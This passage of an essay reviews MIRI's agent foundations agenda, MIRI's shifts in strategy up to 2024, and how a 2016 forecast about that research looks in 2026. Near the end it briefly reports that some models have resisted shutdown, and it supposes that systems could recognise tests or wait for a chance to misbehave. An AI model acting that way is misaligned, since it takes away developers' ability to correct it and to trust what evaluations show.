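MIRI's own results give some support to each side. The success of logical induction suggests that at least part of rationality has a precise theory. Decision theory looks less likely to have one, because its researchers still don't agree on an account of logical counterfactuals.

### MIRI changes course

MIRI's leaders changed their plans several times. In 2016 they added the agenda on machine learning, which Open Philanthropy hoped might lead to better results. In 2017 they began another line of research that involved more engineering, and in 2018 they announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private. In late 2020, MIRI reported that the research begun in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus. Because most of the results were private, outsiders could not check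 whether the ideas were wrong or MIRI had pursued them badly.

At the start of 2024, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team left that year to continue their work independently. MIRI explained that, as AI advanced quickly, Yudkowsky and Soares had become more pessimistic about this kind of research producing significant results in time.

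MIRI's leaders gave up mainly because they thought there was too little time to develop the theory. Their reason overlaps with the forecast that Open Philanthropy's advisers made in 2016, since both concern what happens if powerful AI arrives soon, but the advisers doubted that the theory would suit systems based on deep learning. Someone who accepts MIRI's reason can still believe that the problems are real and unsolved.

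Other researchers have continued to publish on the agenda's topics. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport published on tiling in 2025, Wyeth and colleagues on reflective oracles the same year, and Duclaux and colleagues on open-source games in 2026. Thornley and others have also continued to work on corrigibility. Some work on highly reliable agent design has therefore continued since MIRI withdrew, although Dewey had worried that others would neglect it.

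### The forecast after ten years

The advisers' 20-year forecast runs to 2036, so it is now halfway through. It applies only if deep learning leads to transformative AI, and deep learning has produced the most capable systems of 2026.

The evidence so far mostly supports the programme's critics. Developers have changed how models behave through human feedback, written rules and training methods that they test on benchmarks. None of these methods requires a logical inductor or updateless decision theory. Dewey suggested that if the theory were going to apply to advanced AI, some early results should already help with existing systems. The work on collusion between programs comes fairly close to doing so, but nobody can yet apply its proofs to language models.

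Some situations the agenda described have nevertheless arisen in deep learning systems. One of Anthropic's models has helped train a more capable one, and some models have resisted shutdown. These cases count against Karnofsky's 2012 prediction that the distinction between good and bad goals would probably be unimportant, since a model can be very capable and still act against its developers' wishes. They are weaker evidence against the advisers' doubt that MIRI's solutions would be useful, because Anthropic judged its new model by test scores, without a theorem about trusting successors.

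Deep learning could also undermine the forecast by speeding up work on the theory. Language models already wrote most of the code that Duclaux and colleagues used to check their proofs. If such models can do years of mathematical work in weeks, the theory might mature sooner than the advisers or MIRI's leaders expected. People would still have to decide which definitions are worth studying, and a model that proves theorems quickly may be no better than people at deciding this.

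Settling the dispute between Dewey and Soares would take more than further theorems. Dewey would have reason to raise his estimate if someone used the theory to predict or fix a fault in a trained model that ordinary testing had missed. Soares's argument will look weaker if developers align much more capable systems without the theory. But good results so far may not show that developers have succeeded if the systems can recognise tests or wait for a better opportunity to misbehave.
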